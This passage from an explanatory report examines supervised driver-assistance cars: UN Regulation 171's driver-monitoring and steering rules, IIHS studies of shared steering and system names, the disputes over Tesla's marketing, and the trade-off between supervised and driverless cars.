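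The car's attention rating also gives drivers feedback on lapses that had no consequences, which ordinary use does not. But the rating comes at the end of the trip, when drivers may not know which moments lowered it. They would probably learn more from a replay of the three longest periods when they looked away, with the distance the car covered during each, than from a rating of "low".

Drivers who return from a suspension may behave better even if they learned nothing from it. Someone who collects five low ratings may have had an unusually bad few weeks, and the next few would tend to be better anyway. Tesla could better estimate the suspension's effect by comparing drivers who only just reached the limit with those who stopped one rating short of it. The two groups should be similar except that one lost access for ten days.

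### What a camera can enforce

The older Teslas in Mueller and colleagues' study used the force on the steering wheel to measure attention, and their drivers learned to apply enough force while looking away more. Regulation 171 requires a car to monitor both the driver's hands and eyes. Above 10 km/h, the permitted delays for a driver who keeps looking away add up as follows.

| Time since the driver looked away | Latest required response | Distance covered at 120 km/h |
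|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | A visual request to look at the road, usually with a sound or vibration | 167 m |
| 8 seconds | A stronger warning, with a sound or vibration | 267 m |
| 13 seconds | An instruction to take control at once | 433 m |
| 18 seconds | The car starts to bring itself to a safe stop | 600 m |

A manufacturer may act sooner or skip stages. Under the original rules for hands, the car must make its first hands-on request within 5 seconds of the driver letting go, or within 10 if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. Tesla's update after the Williston crash could allow two minutes.

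These limits are much tighter than those in the cars that researchers have studied over months, but drivers could still learn to work around them. The regulation allows a manufacturer to count a driver as attentive again after as little as 0.2 seconds of looking at the road, if that is long enough for the situation. If a car applied only that minimum, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.9 seconds and glance up for 0.2, spending 96% of the time not watching the road without ever receiving a warning. The drafters foresaw this and require manufacturers to respond to repeated short glances away, but each company chooses its own method, and what drivers learn will depend on how well that method works.

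The drafters acknowledge that current monitoring detects only physical signs of disengagement, and they expect drivers to supervise less as systems improve.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began rating these safeguards in March 2024. Of the first 14 systems it tested, it rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. To earn a good rating, a system had to, among other things, monitor the driver's eyes and hands, issue several kinds of alert in quick succession, lock out drivers who ignored them, and change lanes only with the driver's agreement. The public ratings give manufacturers a reason to improve, as crash-test ratings have for decades. But they assess design features rather than drivers' behaviour, and the cars in that first round are now nearly three years old.

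RDW, the Dutch authority, argues that continuous and strict monitoring of the driver makes Tesla's system at least as safe as other driver assistance systems. That comparison does not show whether the system is safer than driving the same car by hand. RDW says it tested and assessed the system for more than 18 months and now supervises cars in use more closely than usual.

Electrek (2026) reports that the testing behind the approval included 1.6 million kilometres (about a million miles) on EU roads, more than 13,000 ride-alongs with customers and over 4,500 track scenarios. If testers had to take over from the system once every 200,000 miles, they would have seen about five such cases, too few to estimate precisely how often it fails. A ride-along also can't show how a customer will supervise the car after six months of using it alone.

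### Sharing the steering wheel

Monitoring is meant to detect drivers who have already stopped paying attention. Another approach is to keep drivers doing part of the driving. With cooperative steering, the driver can move the car to one side of its lane, perhaps to give a lorry more room, and the automation keeps helping to steer. In other cars, the same movement stops the automation from steering.

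IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes an online survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used one of four manufacturers' systems. The four systems happened to cover every combination of two design choices.

| | Driver must keep hands on the wheel | Hands-free driving allowed in some conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps helping when the driver steers within the lane | Nissan/Infiniti ProPILOT Assist | Ford BlueCruise |
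| Stops steering when the driver steers | Tesla Autopilot | General Motors Super Cruise |

The owners watched motorway videos from the driver's point of view. In the first, the road was clear. In the second, the car passed a pickup with a loaded trailer whose wheels were touching the lane line. In the third, the pickup and trailer had been weaving in and out of their lane. After each video, the owners said whether they would steer to one side of their own lane and whether they would put their hands on the wheel.

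| Owners with shared steering, compared with the others | Clear road | Steady trailer | Weaving trailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they would steer to one side | 36% more likely | 26% more likely | 29% more likely |
| Said they would keep their hands off the wheel | Similar | 40% less likely | 48% less likely |

The difference in how many owners would keep their hands off the wheel appeared only when there was a reason to be nervous, as one would want. The percentages are relative, so their practical importance depends on how many people would keep their hands off. If 20% of owners without shared steering would keep their hands off beside the weaving trailer, about 10% of owners with it would.

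Most owners thought their own system kept helping when they steered, whether or not it did, so knowing how the car works can't by itself explain the difference in their answers. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that a system that switches off whenever the driver steers makes drivers less willing to intervene, because reactivating it each time is a nuisance. If she is right, a system's design can shape drivers' habits in ways that a quiz about how it works would not detect.

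The survey recorded what people watching a video said they would do, not what they do when driving. IIHS also didn't assign the cars at random, so Tesla and Nissan buyers may differ in ways that affect their answers. The four systems also differ in more than their steering. A stronger test would film drivers of one car model for several months, with shared steering switched on for half of them and off for the rest.

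Regulation 171 permits this kind of steering but doesn't require it. A driver must be able to override the steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag. The system may also keep assisting while the driver makes small corrections, for example around a pothole. In the experiment by George and colleagues, drivers felt less in control when their steering conflicted with the car's, which suggests that the details of the design matter.

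### Keeping the system to suitable roads

A manufacturer can also design the system to switch off where it doesn't work well, so that drivers don't have to judge this themselves. Under Regulation 171, the manufacturer declares the system's limits, and the system must aim to detect them. If it detects that it has passed one, it must stop assisting in a controlled way and tell the driver immediately. If it can't detect a particular limit, the manufacturer must convince the approval authority that this is safe. In 2016, Tesla's manual advised against using Autopilot on the kind of road where the car let Joshua Brown use it. A manufacturer seeking approval under these rules would have to account for that kind of gap.

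The regulation still lets the manufacturer decide how wide the limits should be. It defines a highway as a road where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited and a physical barrier or similar separation divides the two directions. The definition doesn't mention junctions, so it might not have excluded crossing traffic like the lorry that Brown hit.

Since 2024, the UN's members have widened what these systems may do. Amendments that became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025) let cars start some manoeuvres by themselves and leave out the request to hold the wheel. UNECE's *UN R171* (2024) lists both changes as purposes of the proposal. According to UNECE's *UN R171* (2026), a second set of amendments covers manoeuvres that the car starts on roads other than highways, strengthens the monitoring of drivers, and requires manufacturers to report serious crashes and other data to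 the authorities.

At a January 2026 meeting of the UN working party, China's representative asked whether there was any evidence that the earlier versions of the regulation were safe enough, and whether anyone had evaluated them before amending them again. Norway's representative asked much the same. The head of the drafting group replied that each set of amendments added new uses and was not meant to fix safety deficiencies, which did not answer their questions. The working party's chair said the regulation was expected to improve safety and that he would welcome data from all delegations.

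Norway also had reservations about the new set. Its representative liked the stronger monitoring but feared that combining hands-off driving with manoeuvres the car starts itself would make these systems too similar to ones that need no supervision. On most days, drivers might not see a difference. UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records that in May, Norway asked what safety benefit a proposed category of "highway-like" roads would bring, and China objected that the category didn't fit its own classification of roads.

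The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels group that campaigns for safer roads, objects to both the technology and the approval process. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) warned that an unelected committee, meeting behind closed doors, could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads because one country had approved it. RDW points out that BMW and Ford already have approval for hands-off driving on motorways in Europe. A city street has pedestrians, cyclists and traffic from every side, so a supervisor there has more to watch and, at low speed, often has no time to wait and see whether the car will brake.

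### Names and advertising

Drivers start learning about a system from its name and advertisements, before they have driven the car. Teoh (2020) of IIHS, cited by Mueller and colleagues, surveyed about 2,000 American drivers, telling them only the names of several systems and not who made them. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, against 33% or fewer for each of the other names. This is good evidence that a name can shape expectations, but weaker evidence about owners, who after a few months have also learned from driving the car and from its warnings when they let go of the wheel.

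Under Regulation 171, manufacturers must not describe a system in a way that misleads customers about its abilities or level of automation. According to the regulation's introduction, they also should not advertise it with terms that national authorities have judged misleading. Tesla renamed its system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, which shows that such pressure can work.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles took longer to get Tesla to change its marketing. In 2022 it accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability. Landymore writes that Tesla added the word "Supervised" after the department brought its case. In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled customers, but gave the company time to change its marketing before suspending its licence to sell cars. In February 2026 the department announced that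 Tesla had stopped using the name Autopilot in its Californian marketing and would keep its licence. During those three and a half years, hundreds of thousands of people learned what the system was from its old names.

A ban on certain words also doesn't restrict the rest of a company's advertising. Landymore reports that Tesla has posted videos of owners drinking espresso while the car drives, and that Elon Musk often says the cars can drive themselves, whereas the manuals tell drivers to be ready to intervene at any moment. An owner who sees both may reasonably believe the video and assume the manual is just being legally cautious.

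Tesla has also recommended that sleepy drivers switch the system on. A tired driver who is going to continue anyway may be safer with the car steering. But the advice might also persuade drivers to keep going when they would otherwise have stopped to rest, and they would then be supervising the car when they are least able to. Landymore describes a crash in October 2026 in which a Tesla with the system engaged hit a stationary police car and seriously injured two officers. The driver had allegedly fallen asleep, but Landymore gives no indication that he or she was following Tesla's advice.

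Britain's Act makes it an offence to market a car to ordinary users in a way likely to confuse them about whether it can drive itself safely without monitoring, and lets the government reserve certain terms for authorised vehicles. Chinese officials told carmakers in April 2025 to avoid terms such as "autonomous driving" for assistance systems. Regulators can justify such rules without proving that a name causes crashes, because buyers have a right to an accurate description. Nobody has shown how much safer an accurate name makes supervision.

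### Where the rules stand in December 2026

UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) confirms that the second set of amendments to Regulation 171 passed in June. Countries normally have six months to object once the UN has notified them, so the amendments are unlikely to become binding before the end of the year.

In the EU, Tesla's system depends on a different procedure, which is meant for new technologies, according to the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026). The committee of member states that may vote on the system this month has already met twice without voting. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the committee's meeting was postponed from 1 December to 15 December.

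| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171, original version | In force since 22 September 2024 |
| First amendments (hands-off driving, manoeuvres the car starts) | Binding since 26 September 2025 |
| Second amendments (such manoeuvres away from highways) | Adopted in June 2026 |
| EU-wide approval of Tesla's system | Undecided; national approvals in 12 countries |
| EU driving licence directive | In force; national laws due by 26 November 2028 |
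| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed in May 2024; government plan is for full implementation in the second half of 2027 |
| China's standard for combined driver assistance | Draft published in September 2025; still in development in January 2026 |
| California's case against Tesla | Finding against Tesla in December 2025; no suspension after it changed its marketing |

### Why Google stopped asking people to supervise

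All five levers are based on the assumption that the public should supervise automated cars. Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, decided against having the public do this after a trial with its own employees.

In 2012 Google lent automated Lexus cars to employees who didn't work on the project, for the motorway part of their commute. The employees promised to watch the road the whole time, and they knew that cameras in the car were recording them. Google reported in October 2015 that one of them had turned round at 65 mph to look in the back for a laptop to charge his phone. In 2017 John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told journalists that the recordings also showed people putting on make-up and napping. Google concluded that people trust the technology quickly once they see it working and then find it hard to return to driving. It gave up on a motorway assistant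 and set out to build a car that would need no help from the person inside.

Google never published how many employees behaved like this, or how often, and the story helps a company that later sold rides in driverless cars. But Google made its decision before it had such a service to sell, and the later findings from Tempe and the Volvo trials are consistent with what it saw. The volunteers had been instructed, had made a direct promise and were on camera, which is more than most owners have, but their cars did not react when they looked away. The trial is therefore strong evidence against relying on good intentions, but weaker evidence against a modern car that warns its driver within five seconds.

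Google still used human supervision, but was selective about who did it. It continued to employ test drivers, whom a company can train, rotate and dismiss.

### Could supervised systems bring benefits sooner?

Supporters of supervised systems reply that waiting has drawbacks. Waymo's driverless cars serve only certain cities, while an owner can take a Level 2 car almost anywhere today. Robotaxis don't operate where people such as Joan Spalding, the 89-year-old on the mountain road in Colorado, need them. Recordings from millions of supervised cars also help engineers improve the software, which might bring driverless cars to everyone sooner.

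If supervised cars do speed up the development of driverless cars, they could be worth having even if they were slightly more dangerous in the meantime. In the earlier example, 2,000 of a country's 40,000 annual road deaths happen in the driving that automation would take over. If driverless cars would prevent 80% of those 2,000 deaths, introducing them one year sooner would save 1,600 lives. If supervised cars raised the risk by 10% for five years beforehand, they would cause 1,000 extra deaths, for a net gain of 600 lives. If they brought driverless cars forward by only six months, they would save 800 lives, for a net loss of 200.

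Whether supervised cars reduce deaths overall therefore depends on how much sooner they lead to driverless ones. Waymo reached a driverless service without selling a supervised one, so private supervisors aren't essential. But it did so slowly and at great expense, preparing each area in detail, and a fleet of customers' cars may cover a whole country sooner. Even if fewer people died overall, there would still be a question of fairness, because the extra deaths in the first five years would include pedestrians and other drivers who had never agreed to take part.

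Drivers can also get much of the safety benefit without becoming supervisors. Mueller and colleagues distinguish crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking and lane departure warnings, from partial automation, which they class as a convenience. With automatic emergency braking, the driver still steers and watches the road, and the system brakes only when the driver has failed to. Regulation 171 requires every approved car to have this feature, along with a system that warns of or prevents lane departure. Showing that partial automation saves lives would require comparing a car that has it with the same car equipped with only these crash-avoidance features, on the same roads.

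In 2024 IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, found no convincing evidence that partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars prevented more crashes than the cars' crash-avoidance features already did. The early benefit in those cars was mainly comfort. Their systems were simpler than the ones Europe is now considering, so a newer system might do better.
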